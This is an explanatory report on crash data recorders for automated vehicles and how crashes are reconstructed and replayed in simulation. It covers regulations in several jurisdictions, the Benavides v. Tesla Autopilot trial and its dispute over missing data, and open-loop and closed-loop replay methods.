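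The "reason" field can record why the system changed state, for instance that it stopped because a sensor had failed. The regulation does not require an explanation of why a network chose 17 mph rather than 12. Similarly, the rule on remote staff requires the recorder to log that the car sent a request or that a remote operator sent an input, but not necessarily what either contained.

The regulation leaves the rules on who can access the data to EU or national law. It sets no minimum number of days for keeping the data, and once the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. The data must survive a severe crash and be readable through the car's diagnostic port, and the manufacturer must protect it against tampering.

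Britain has not yet decided exactly what automated vehicles must record. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answerable for how an approved car drives itself, but it leaves the details of data recording to secondary legislation, which was unfinished when Chen and Hynd published their advice in May 2025. They expect a DSSAD record to establish whether the company or the person on board is liable, though a claimant who has to prove a defect would need more than that record.

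### What the car detected

China requires much more under its standard GB 44497-2024, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Intelligent and connected vehicle* (2024), which took effect on 1 January 2026 for new models seeking approval. The standard allows two types of recorder. Type I saves detailed data around an event, while Type II records continuously whenever the automated system is on. Passenger cars and light vans may have either, but buses and heavier trucks need Type II.

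The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's consultation draft, *Intelligent and connected vehicle*, describes what a Type I recorder stores, though some figures may have changed before the final version. The recorder saves data from 15 seconds before an event until up to 5 seconds after it. Ten times a second, it stores the type, relative position and relative speed of objects the system has detected, with room for at least nine. Four times a second, it stores an image of the road and the steering and acceleration the system requested. If the car relies on a driver to take over, the recorder also stores whether the driver was in the seat and able to do so.

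With this record, an investigator in Santa Monica could check when the girl first appeared in the list of objects and whether the software had classed her as a pedestrian, then compare the list with the images. A car braking at 7.5 m/s², which is hard but realistic, slows from 17 mph to 6 mph in about two-thirds of a second, long enough for only two or three images.

Under the draft, the recorder stores only the most probable type for each object, so an investigator couldn't see if the network had rated "cyclist" and "pedestrian" almost equally likely. Oddly, the draft also requires the version number of the recorder's software but not that of the driving software.

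The Type I trigger is a more serious problem. It responds to a collision above a set threshold or a braking request above 5 m/s². A policy that never detects a pedestrian will not request hard braking, and hitting the pedestrian may not reach the collision threshold. The recorder could then save no images or object list from one of the policy's worst failures. Type II recorders avoid this problem by keeping at least eight hours of continuous data.

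To allow outside access, the draft requires a manufacturer either to use a standard port and protocol or to give third parties a way to extract the data independently, with a public manual. But a Type I recorder whose event memory is full of locked crash records may erase them once the manufacturer has copied them all to its own server, which would leave the manufacturer with the only copy.

The UN is moving in the same direction. Its vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules come in two versions because countries belong to different treaties. One is UN Regulation 185, a number assigned in late revisions listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The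 United Nations (2026) issued formal notice of it on 30 July. Countries have six months to object, so it should come into force in early 2027 for those that don't. The other version is a global technical regulation for a group of countries that includes the United States. It takes effect only through each country's own rulemaking, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing on the draft, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

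The new rules require vehicles to have a Data Storage System for Automated Driving, or DSSAD (UN News, 2026). A separate working group drew up the recording requirements, which are now in an annex to each version of the rules (GlobalAutoRegs, *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA*). The group recommended recording time-stamped events and continuous data around a trigger such as a collision, including vehicle dynamics and sensor information (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, *DSSAD guidance document*). Before the vote, it agreed to make images mandatory from 7 seconds before the trigger to 7 seconds after it (proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs). The data must be retrievable through an interface that follows a publicly available standard (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation document*).

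An older California law, section 38750 of the Vehicle Code, dates from 2012 and requires an autonomous vehicle to store its "autonomous technology sensor data" for at least 30 seconds before a collision, in a read-only format. The data must then be kept for three years. Taken literally, this covers the largest item on the replay list. But the statute does not define sensor data, so a company could argue that processed or summarised readings are enough. It also gives an injured person no right to see the data.

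### Can the records show why the policy acted as it did?

The table compares these mandates with the replay list.

| Mandate | Sensor data | Internal outputs | Commands and motion | Other items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US EDR rule (Part 563) | None | None | Speed, braking and throttle | Sampling times |
| UN Regulation 157 | None | Changes of control, takeover requests, emergency manoeuvres, failures | None | Software identifier; date and time |
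| Germany, section 63a | None | Changes of control, takeover requests, faults | None | Time and position |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 (2022 text) | None | 17 kinds of event, some with reasons | None beyond the events | Software identifier; time and position; events marking remote requests and inputs |
| China, GB 44497 (consultation draft) | Images four times a second | Detected objects with type, position and speed | Requested steering and acceleration; vehicle motion | Time and position; version of the recorder's own software |
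| UN Regulation 185 (working group's proposals) | Images from 7 seconds before a trigger to 7 seconds after | Changes of control, exits from permitted conditions, fallback responses | Vehicle dynamics | Time stamps |
| California, section 38750 | At least 30 seconds before a collision | Not specified | Not specified | Three-year retention |

The records required by UN Regulation 157, section 63a and the EU regulation show who was driving but not why the policy acted as it did. The American EDR rule does not guarantee even a record of who was driving. The records required by the Chinese standard can take an investigator part of the way towards explaining the policy's actions.

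A list of detected objects can show whether the car never detected the girl or detected her and kept going, which may be all a jury needs in a case like *Benavides*. But it can't show why a network missed someone, or what change to the software would have prevented it. An analyst has to run the software to find that out, which requires the weights.

The Chinese draft lets manufacturers define the range of objects to match what their system can perceive. That is reasonable for a modular design, but it is unclear what the maker of a pure end-to-end network would list.

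No mandate in the table requires enough data for a full replay. The American, German, EU and Chinese requirements omit calibration, map versions and random seeds, and none of them gives an injured person access to the weights. Companies often keep much more than the law requires, as the data later recovered from the Tesla in *Benavides* illustrates. The evidence may therefore exist even where no rule requires it, but the company decides what to keep beyond the legal minimum.

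### Crash reports are not logs

NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes in which an ADS or a Level 2 system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. It does not require vehicles to record data. Companies fill in a form with the place, the road conditions, the speed, any injuries and a short narrative. They also list what kinds of data exist, such as video or an EDR file, but do not have to attach them.

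An amendment in June 2025 loosened the order. Companies now have five days to report the most serious crashes, instead of one. They no longer have to report a Level 2 crash just because a vehicle needed towing. For an ADS, they must report a crash that causes only property damage if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep some answers in their crash reports confidential, including the software version, their description of the crash and whether the car was within its permitted operating conditions. Public copies of the reports may therefore omit these details.

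The reports are still useful for starting an investigation. Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica crash on the day it happened and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA opened its investigation the day the report was filed, citing the report. The agency can then demand logs from the company, but an injured person generally has to get them through a court.

California also relies on company reports. In April 2025 its Department of Motor Vehicles proposed that companies report more often on system failures, immobilised vehicles and hard braking. Such reports could expose a pattern across a fleet, but they would not let anyone replay a crash.

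### Recorders that go further, and the objections to them

*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the social scientist Marina Jirotka, proposed that robots and autonomous systems carry the equivalent of a flight recorder, which would continuously store sensor data and relevant internal states. Winfield and Jirotka argued that investigators would need this record to discover how and why a robot had caused an accident, and that the public was unlikely to trust such machines without it. "Ethical" refers to the accountability the recorder would make possible, not to any moral judgement by the device. The proposal comes closer to the replay list than most of the mandates do, but replay would still need the matching software.

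Engineering bodies have written narrower standards for cars. SAE J3197, first published in 2020, defines a common format for a data logger that supplements the EDR by recording what an automated system perceived and did around a crash. The abstract of IEEE 1616.1 (2023), a standard from an engineers' association, describes data elements for Levels 3 to 5 and a lock on the car's diagnostic port. Both standards are voluntary unless a regulator adopts them. An IEEE group asked NHTSA to write 1616.1 into the EDR rule and called the agency's proposed delay a "failure of regulatory duty", but NHTSA went ahead with the delay.

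In the argument over that delay, the cost objection depended heavily on what a recorder had to store. Suppliers told NHTSA that storing 20 seconds of data would require more memory and larger capacitors, which keep the recorder powered long enough to save its data if the crash cuts the electricity. They said the changes might also require new crash tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety replied that manufacturers needed only minor software changes and a little extra memory.

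NHTSA estimated that the slower schedule would save the industry between $35.5 million and $89.8 million. If Americans buy about 15 million new vehicles a year, the schedule postpones the requirement for the equivalent of about 37 million vehicles, so it saves roughly $1 to $2.50 per vehicle. That is very little to spend on a longer record of a serious crash. The manufacturers' argument about timing was stronger, because redesigning a model halfway through its production run costs more than making the change in the next version.

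Raw sensor data takes up a lot of storage. A single two-megapixel camera recording 30 colour frames a second, at three bytes per pixel, generates about 5.4 gigabytes in 30 seconds before compression, and a driverless car has many cameras. CLEPA, which represents European parts suppliers, warns in *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026) that excessive DSSAD requirements could needlessly increase the cost of cloud storage. That is a strong objection to keeping all the data from every journey, but a much weaker one to a recorder that continually overwrites its memory and saves 30 seconds of data only after a collision, as long as the trigger detects collisions with pedestrians.

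Privacy is a harder problem, because data that help an injured person can also expose a driver's movements or show bystanders. An anonymous commenter urged NHTSA to pair longer recordings with clear limits on third-party access. The IEEE group chose encryption, with digital keys for the owner and anyone with a legal right to the data. Under the European Commission's approach, when data are read out together with an EDR file, the system replaces dates and times with the number of seconds before the crash. This preserves the sequence that a reconstruction needs without revealing when the journey took place.

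Manufacturers also worry about trade secrets. ITU's *Automated driving safety data protocol* (2021), a report from the UN's telecommunications agency, expects some resistance to sharing crash data because it is commercially sensitive. The concern is much stronger for a policy's weights, which a competitor could copy, than for a list of objects near one car over 20 seconds. Manufacturers can also disclose sensitive material without making it public, because NHTSA already accepts confidential submissions alongside redacted public copies and courts can restrict who sees evidence.

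The same ITU report describes a survey built around the "Molly problem", in which an empty driverless car hits a girl called Molly and there are no witnesses. Most respondents thought such a car would and should record the accident. Their preference for cars with recording equipment was stronger than their willingness to pay for it. The report concludes that the market alone might not provide these recorders and that regulation might be necessary.

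## Was the system or the person driving, and who holds the data that shows it?

After a crash, a Tesla can send the company far more data than any American rule requires the car to record. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the claimants spent more than a year in court trying to get that data. Once they had it, they could answer most questions about what the car did in the last minute before the crash. The parties still disagreed about whether the driver had taken over from Autopilot and whether Tesla should have let him use Autopilot on that road.

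### The crash on Card Sound Road

The *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, sets out the undisputed facts. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was a few miles from home on Card Sound Road in Key Largo, a two-lane rural road with little lighting. Two parts of Autopilot were in use: Autosteer, which kept the car in its lane, and Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which managed its speed and would not exceed 45 mph on this kind of road. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph.

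While the driver reached down for his dropped phone, the car passed the stop sign, went straight through the T junction and hit a parked Tahoe. The Tahoe struck Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Angulo.

McGee later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been watching the road. He settled with Angulo and the Benavides family separately, so the trial was about whether Tesla shared responsibility.

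### The missing snapshot

After a serious crash, a Tesla's Autopilot computer packs video, sensor data and internal records into one file, which Tesla calls a snapshot, and sends it to the company. Tesla can use this file to produce an augmented video of what the software registered. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame*, which draws on the trial transcript and firmly takes the claimants' side, reports that McGee's car sent its snapshot within about three minutes. Tesla's server confirmed receipt, and the car "unlinked" its own copy. Unlinking marks a file's space as free, but the contents stay in memory until something overwrites them.

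The police were the first to ask for the data. Corporal David Riso of the Florida Highway Patrol testified that a Tesla lawyer told him he didn't need a subpoena and dictated what to put in his letter of request. He received call logs and a copy of the owner's manual, but no Autopilot data. In June 2019 he took the car's two main computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later swore that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer. Thadani and Siddiqui reported in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it.

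The claimants asked for the data in May 2023. *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, 2025) gives Tesla's account of what followed. Tesla can look up a snapshot by the ID number of the Autopilot computer or of the trip. Its staff tried both, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent the file. Tesla told the claimants and the court that it had no more data to give them.

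In August 2024 the claimants obtained the two computers from the Highway Patrol, which had kept them for more than five years. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. A hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the claimants, objected because starting the computer could launch a software update and overwrite the unlinked file. The two sides eventually agreed that he could work from an exact copy of the memory. Within minutes he found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot on the night of the crash. Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

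Judge Beth Bloom ruled that Tesla had been negligent and made it pay for recovering and analysing the data. She was not persuaded that it had deliberately withheld or tried to destroy evidence. Tesla's trial lawyer, Joel Smith, told Thadani and Siddiqui that the company had been "clumsy". He told jurors that Tesla would never have hidden the snapshot, because it showed that an attentive driver would have had time to react.

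The claimants' lawyers still believe that Tesla acted intentionally, and an Autopilot engineer testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in its central database. According to Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, a Tesla engineer could not explain how the data had been deleted or moved. Perhaps someone removed the package from one database while its unpacked files stayed on other servers. That would fit both the testimony and Tesla's admission, but it is a guess.

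Even if Tesla's innocent explanation is true, the claimants got the evidence only because the police had kept the hardware and an outsider knew how to read it. Greentheonly says Tesla has since tightened its controls and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

### What the car had detected

The recovered data and other logs give a fairly precise account of the final minute. The table combines times from the court's order with the moment of braking from The Star's *Tesla spars in court over Autopilot alert two seconds before crash* (2025) and the steering-wheel reading from Tesla's post-trial motion (2025). The radar figure comes from the claimants, and the other distances come from the augmented video as Thadani and Siddiqui describe it. Times marked "about" are estimates, and the estimates for the detections assume a steady 62 mph.

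| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 72 | McGee starts overriding the cruise control (the car shows an alert after six seconds of override) |
| 66 | The car displays a message that cruise control will not brake |
| At least 20, until impact | The car registers hands on the steering wheel |
| About 3.8 or more | Radar detects the Tahoe from over 350 feet, according to the claimants |
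| About 1.9 | The video marks a vehicle 170 feet ahead |
| 1.65 | Autopilot aborts with an alert and gives no cause |
| About 1.3 | The video marks a pedestrian 116 feet ahead |
| 0.55 | McGee brakes |

The detection distances greatly affect what the car could have done. Braking hard, at 7.5 m/s², a car needs about 168 feet to stop from 62 mph. If the software had braked when the Tahoe was 170 feet away, the car would have stopped just short of it, but only if the brakes had reached full force instantly. With a delay of three-tenths of a second, it would have hit the Tahoe at about 24 mph, still far better than what happened.

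An audible warning at 170 feet would have achieved much less. A driver who took a second and a half to react would have hit the Tahoe at about 55 mph. If the radar really detected the Tahoe from 350 feet, a warning at that point could have let the same driver stop with room to spare. So the claim that the car should have warned McGee depends heavily on the earlier detection, or on a warning about the stop sign or the end of the road.

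The car's automatic emergency braking and collision warning both worked at speeds up to 90 mph, but neither activated, and the data did not show why. Alan Moore, the claimants' reconstruction expert, listed likely reasons in his report, including the angle of the Tahoe, the lighting and the car's speed. He never firmly concluded that the emergency braking, as Tesla had built it, should have triggered.

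Tesla said instead that the detections came from a "shadow mode" that gathered data for developing future features and had no connection to the brakes or steering. If that is right, the software registered the Tahoe, but the programs that could have stopped the car never received that information. The augmented video alone can't settle this, because it shows what the software registered but not which programs could use that information. Someone would have to trace the connections in the software itself.

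Shadow mode would not necessarily help Tesla under Florida law. Moore's complaint was that Tesla had not designed the car to act on obstacles like this one, and Bloom accepted that this was a design-defect argument. Tesla's better reply was that a car braking for every object beside or beyond its lane will sometimes brake for nothing and risk a rear-end crash. Tesla said that in 2019 NHTSA counted a warning about a vehicle in another lane as a mistake in its tests, and that the claimants had offered no evidence that a broader system would be safer overall.

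### Had McGee overridden Autopilot?

Tesla's reconstruction expert told jurors that McGee had overridden Autopilot and controlled the car for the last 75 seconds (Bolado, 2025, *Tesla Expert Says Autopilot Was Overridden Before Fatal Crash*). This fits the log if it refers to speed, which McGee controlled with the accelerator, but it is misleading about steering. According to the court's order, the car kept steering itself while McGee pressed the accelerator, as Tesla had designed it to. The parties agreed that Autopilot stays engaged when a driver presses the pedal up to 20 percent, and that McGee never pressed it further.

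They disputed whether his foot on the accelerator had also switched off the system's ability to brake. Tesla argued that no car in existence would have stopped "when the driver was telling it to 'go.'" That fairly describes a driver who floors the accelerator to overtake. But holding the pedal down lightly to go faster than the cruise control allows is a much weaker instruction, and it is hard to read as a wish to drive through a stop sign into a parked car. The log records the pedal's position, but how far that position should override the system's braking is a design decision.

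The two sides also disagreed about the alerts. The court's order lists no alert between the cruise-control message and the abort. After the trial, Tesla said McGee had received one audible alert and four visual ones in the last 75 seconds. Tesla's lawyer played the sound of the abort alert for the jury and pressed Mary "Missy" Cummings, the claimants' expert on design and driver monitoring, to agree that it had given McGee enough time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. At 62 mph the car covered about 150 feet in those 1.65 seconds, so braking alone could have slowed it but not stopped it in time. McGee braked 1.1 seconds after the alert. Cummings accepted that he might have been responding to it, but thought he had reacted too slowly for anyone to be sure.

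There was a similar dispute over a label in the map data. Moore testified that the map marked the area as a "restricted Autosteer zone", yet Autopilot neither switched off nor warned the driver. Tesla said it had flagged the road for reduced speed. If both meant the same label, the restriction was probably the 45 mph limit, which McGee could override by pressing the accelerator.

### Would a stricter system have changed what he did?

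Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former adviser to NHTSA, told jurors that Autopilot was "defective" and its driver monitoring inadequate, according to Local 10's *Expert calls Tesla Autopilot ‘defective’ in Miami federal trial* (2025). The best evidence for her view came from McGee's earlier trips. When a driver ignored three warnings to hold the wheel, Autopilot switched itself off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months. He usually pulled over, shifted into park and back into drive, and turned Autopilot on again, which took him two and a half minutes on average. On the night of the crash, he had already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

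Moore argued that Tesla should have suspended Autopilot for a week after each strikeout. The strikeout earlier in the drive would then have left McGee without Autopilot that evening, and he would have had to pay more attention. Tesla pointed out that under a different rule, McGee's earlier strikeouts would have fallen on different days, so the log can't show whether he would have been suspended on 25 April. Moore also argued that the threat of losing Autopilot for a week would have made McGee more careful. The log gives this some support, since he used Autopilot for at least 84 percent of his driving time and plainly hated being without it. Moore also relied on informal conversations with Tesla owners who faced a similar lockout, which is thin evidence. Tesla later adopted a week-long suspension, and the judge thought the company would struggle to argue that such a rule had no effect.

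Even with Autopilot off, McGee might have reached for his phone. Moore conceded that other drivers run that stop sign without any automation, and Cummings conceded that it would be speculative to say what McGee would have done. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that McGee had driven safely through the junction almost 50 times in the same car, and that only his behaviour had changed. That record can support either side. It shows that he knew how to handle the junction, but such experience can also make a driver complacent, and McGee testified that he had been "potentially too comfortable" with the system.

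The steering-wheel data hurt Tesla's case more than the company acknowledged. Tesla stressed that McGee's hands were on the wheel throughout the last 20 seconds, as proof that he was in control. But by Tesla's own account, he was holding the wheel with one hand and feeling around on the floor with the other. The monitoring system measured force on the wheel, so it registered him as engaged while he was looking for his phone. The claimants had alleged this very weakness, and a camera pointed at his face might have detected that he was distracted.

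Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the underlying issue as the old product liability question of how far companies must go to make their products foolproof. Tesla argued that any safety feature, even a seat belt, may embolden a few reckless drivers, and that punishing the maker for this would discourage useful inventions. This argument is strong against a claimant who points only to the misuse, but weaker when the company's own log had recorded the same driver misusing the same feature 23 times.

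### The verdict and the appeal

On 1 August 2025, after deliberating for less than a day, the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible. The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was $42.57 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages, so Tesla owed about $243 million. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had turned down an offer to settle for $60 million.

Law360 called the verdict the first to find Autopilot defective, but it is hard to say which defect the jury found. The claimants had offered several theories, covering the roads where Autopilot worked, the driver monitoring, the emergency braking and the warnings. Tesla complained in its post-trial motion that nobody could tell which the jury had accepted. It also argued that the dispute over the snapshot had tainted the trial. Bloom had ruled that Tesla's handling of the data was irrelevant to punitive damages,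 but she let the claimants argue in closing that it showed "consciousness of guilt" about the defects. Cummings told the press afterwards that she thought the jury had awarded punitive damages because of a cover-up. If she was right, much of the award was for what Tesla did with the evidence, and its size is a poor measure of how badly Autopilot performed.

In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She wrote that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict and that Tesla had raised no new arguments, Insurance Journal reported.

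Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. On 9 July 2026, the attorneys general of those three states filed a brief supporting Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, they want the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial. Failing that, they ask it to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court multiplies only Tesla's share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million, which is $72 million less than the $200 million in punitive damages the jury awarded. If it multiplies the full $129 million, the limit would be well above the award and wouldn't reduce it.

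The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that campaigns for business interests, filed a brief the same day. Its lawyer argued in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that punitive damages have no legal basis when the jury put most of the blame on the driver. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other trade groups also ask for a reversal in their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America*.

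### The crash in Katy, Texas

On 19 June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman, Martha Avila, in her front room. The street ends at a T junction, as Card Sound Road does, and the car went straight on. The driver told police that Autopilot had been on. He also said he had passed out, according to The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home*.

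This time Tesla produced data within four days. Ashok Elluswamy, speaking for the company, wrote on X that the driver had pressed the accelerator to 100 percent, reached 73 mph and kept the pedal down even after the crash (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), published on 15 July, largely supports this account. The driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and then overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way. The car was doing more than 70 mph on a street with a 30 mph limit.

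The driver was right that the system had been on, but he had overridden it, as Tesla said. The Associated Press reported that the finding suggested the software was not to blame (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web wrongly reported that the NTSB had said the driver caused the crash, when the NTSB had called its findings preliminary and had not yet determined the probable cause.

Electrek (2026) suggested that the software could still have contributed if it made a mistake and the driver hit the wrong pedal while trying to correct it. The pedal reading alone can't rule this out. Going from 30 to 70 mph would have taken more than three and a half seconds even at half the force of gravity, which is too long for a brief slip, but drivers who think they are on the brake often push harder as the car speeds up. Investigators need to know what the software was doing just before the pedal moved. Electrek's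 theory looks poor if the software was already slowing the car for the junction, and much more plausible if the car was heading for the house at speed under the software's control.

The log also doesn't show whether the driver pressed the pedal by mistake, while unconscious, or on purpose. The Next Web reports that his phone contained searches for "Tesla FSD not aggressive enough", which may suggest he was impatient with the software but don't show why he pressed the pedal that evening. Footage of the driver would be better evidence, if the car saved any.

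Transport Topics reports that Tesla has been sued over the death. Tesla's argument that a car should obey a driver who presses the accelerator is much stronger when the pedal is pressed 100 percent than when it is pressed less than 20 percent. The claimants could still ask why a car with cameras facing a house allowed full power on a residential street. Because it was a 2025 car, Tesla also could not defend it by pointing to the limits of 2019 technology.

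## How is a recorded crash replayed in simulation?

An analyst replays a crash by running the car's software again on the data the car recorded. An analyst who only needs to know what the software detected and decided can read this from the outputs without changing the recording. To find out what would have happened if the car had acted differently, the analyst has to let the software drive a simulated car through a reconstruction of the scene. Models have to supply part of that reconstruction, because the car recorded only what happened.

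### Preserving the evidence and rebuilding the scene

To keep everything else unchanged, the analyst starts by copying the car's memory before anyone switches on its computer, as the two sides eventually agreed to do in *Benavides*, and works from the copy. The analyst should also take a digital fingerprint of the software release, the map and the calibration files, so the other side can later confirm that nobody swapped a file. Ideally, the analyst runs the software on the same model of computer as the car's, because a different chip can round numbers differently.

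Next, the analyst works out where the car, the parked vehicles and the people were at each moment, using one clock and one set of coordinates. The car's log supplies most of this, but not what was hidden from the car's sensors. In Santa Monica, a school surveillance camera may have filmed the girl while the SUV still blocked the car's view of her. To use such a video, the analyst has to line it up with the log, for example by matching the frame in which the brake lights come on to the logged braking command.

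The speeds of other road users often have to be estimated from video too. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, Zhou (2025) rebuilt Chinese crashes by counting the frames a vehicle took to pass between two reference points and dividing the distance by the time. The result can be rough. At 25 frames a second, a car doing about 17 mph covers three metres in ten frames, so miscounting by one frame changes the estimate to 15.3 or 18.6 mph. Reference points ten metres apart would cut the error to about half a mile per hour.

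### Open-loop replay and the reproduction check

In open-loop replay, the analyst feeds the recorded sensor data to the software and reads its outputs without letting them change the scene. Developers do this routinely. TIER IV publishes a tool that runs Autoware, an open-source driving system, on recorded logs to check how well it senses its surroundings and works out its position. The documentation for openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, describes a "process replay" test that runs a recorded stretch of driving through individual programs and compares the results with those of an earlier replay known to be good. The test fails if an engineer has accidentally changed a program's behaviour.

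In a reproduction check, a crash investigator runs the software version that was running in the crash on the recorded inputs and compares its outputs with those the car logged. This check should come before any experiment with different software. If a replay can't reproduce what the software did on the road, there is little reason to trust its predictions of what the software would have done in other circumstances. The investigator should compare each stage separately, from detected objects to planned path to commands.

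An exact match between a replay and the original drive can be hard to get. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Apollo's planning program, or planner, always produces the same path from the same input, but that input is a snapshot of the latest messages it has received from other programs. The recording shows when each program sent a message but not when the planner received it, so investigators can't tell from the recording which messages a given snapshot contained.

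Huai and colleagues therefore reconstructed each snapshot. The planner must have taken it after receiving the message that triggered the planning step and before publishing the resulting path. Their method picks a random moment in that interval, favours the newest messages available then, and never uses a message older than one the planner has already used. It then runs the planner on the reconstructed snapshot and measures the distance between the new path and the original.

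The method was tested on 658 simulated scenes in which Apollo had crashed. When the scenes were simply rerun, between 86 and 91 percent of the collisions recurred each time, and only 471, or 72 percent, recurred in all nine reruns. With the reconstructed snapshots, the planner produced the faulty path every time in all 658 cases. The method also exactly reproduced about 97 percent of the planner's individual outputs, compared with about half a percent for simple reruns.

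The study used simulated crashes and tested only the planner, so the test would not catch a failure to detect somebody, which happens earlier, in perception. An end-to-end network has no separate planner to isolate, so the analyst would have to reconstruct which camera frames the network used and what it had carried over from earlier frames. But the study does show that a rerun can fail even when the analyst has the right software, because the messages may arrive in a different order.

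The analyst also has to decide how close a match must be. Huai and colleagues based their tolerance on the reruns. The median distance between the planned paths was 0.23 metres in reruns that reproduced the collision and about 17 metres in those that did not. These distances combine the errors at every point along a path, so a path of 100 points that are each 70 centimetres off would have a distance of 7 metres. An investigator could similarly set a tolerance by first measuring how much the crash version varies when run repeatedly on the same recording.

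### How quickly the recording stops matching

Once the software acts differently from the record, the recorded images no longer match where the car would be. Suppose a car drove at a steady 17 mph (7.6 m/s), and an analyst replays that stretch with a new version of the software that brakes gently, at 3 m/s². After *t* seconds, the car should be ½ × 3 × *t*² metres behind its recorded position.

| Time since braking began | Speed the car should have | Speed in the recording | Error in position |
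|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 7.3 m/s | 7.6 m/s | 1.5 cm |
| 0.5 seconds | 6.1 m/s | 7.6 m/s | 38 cm |
| 1 second | 4.6 m/s | 7.6 m/s | 1.5 m |
| 2 seconds | 1.6 m/s | 7.6 m/s | 6 m |

The error is trivial after a tenth of a second. But after one second, a pedestrian who is 6 metres away in the recording should be 7.5 metres away, so she appears 25 percent taller in the image than she should. The software also receives data implying that its brakes don't work, and it may respond by braking harder, but the recorded car still reaches her however hard the software brakes.

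Open-loop replay can show whether a new version would have started braking earlier, but not whether it would have avoided hitting the pedestrian. The surrounding traffic also doesn't react to what the new version does. Waymo (2026) compares open-loop replay to stepping into a video in which the other vehicles move but are "completely indifferent to your actions".

Closed-loop re-simulation removes the mismatch by letting the software's actions change what happens next. The simulator gives the software a view of the scene, and the software returns a steering and braking command. A physics model works out how far the car moves, and the other road users move too. The simulator then produces the next view from the car's new position. This cycle typically repeats 20 or more times per simulated second.

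The analyst should first run the crash version in the closed loop. If the simulated car misses a pedestrian whom the real car hit, the reconstruction contains an error, and showing that a modified version also misses her would prove nothing.

### Supplying views that the car never recorded

If the simulated car brakes earlier than the real one did, or swerves, it reaches positions from which the real car's cameras recorded no images. The simplest solution is object-level simulation, which skips the sensors and gives the planner a list of objects with their positions and speeds. This takes little computing power and needs no artificial images, but the analyst has to assume what the perception software would have detected from the new position. The method is no use for a crash in which the software failed to detect someone, and a pure end-to-end network cannot take a list of objects as input.

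An analyst can also draw the scene with computer graphics and generate artificial camera and lidar data from it. CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, does this with the Unreal video-game engine. But a network trained on real images may respond differently to drawn ones, which tend to be too clean. The analyst can test for this by drawing the crash exactly as it happened and checking whether the software detects the same objects at the same moments as in the log.

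People outside the company often have to replace the software as well as the images. *Modelling and Simulating Automated Vehicular Functions in Critical Situations* (2023), by researchers in Budapest, reconstructed the Tempe crash and two Tesla crashes with a generic emergency-braking program. The Tempe reconstruction used a default Honda, and a cyclist replaced the pedestrian pushing a bicycle because of the simulator's limitations. The simulated car avoided the collision once the researchers widened the camera's field of view. This result is very weak evidence about Uber's software, though it may be useful to designers of braking systems.

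Neural scene reconstruction starts from the crash recording. One popular version, 3D Gaussian splatting, represents the street as a huge number of soft coloured blobs and adjusts them until they reproduce the recorded images. The analyst can then render the street from a slightly different position. This works well near the original route, but Waymo (2026) notes that the images degrade when the simulated route strays too far from it, because the cameras never recorded what the new view should show.

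This makes early braking easier to reconstruct than swerving. A braking car stays on a path that its cameras filmed, although the simulator still has to move the people and vehicles around it to the right places. Swerving might reveal the area behind a parked SUV, which the cameras never filmed.

A generative world model, trained on other footage, generates images to fill such gaps. In February 2026, Waymo announced one built on Genie 3, a general-purpose model from Google DeepMind. Waymo's model produces both camera and lidar data. A simulation can follow a real event and then switch to generated images when the simulated car departs from what the real one did. The model can also turn dashcam video into a simulation of what a Waymo car's sensors would have recorded, which could be attractive when the only footage of a crash comes from a bystander.

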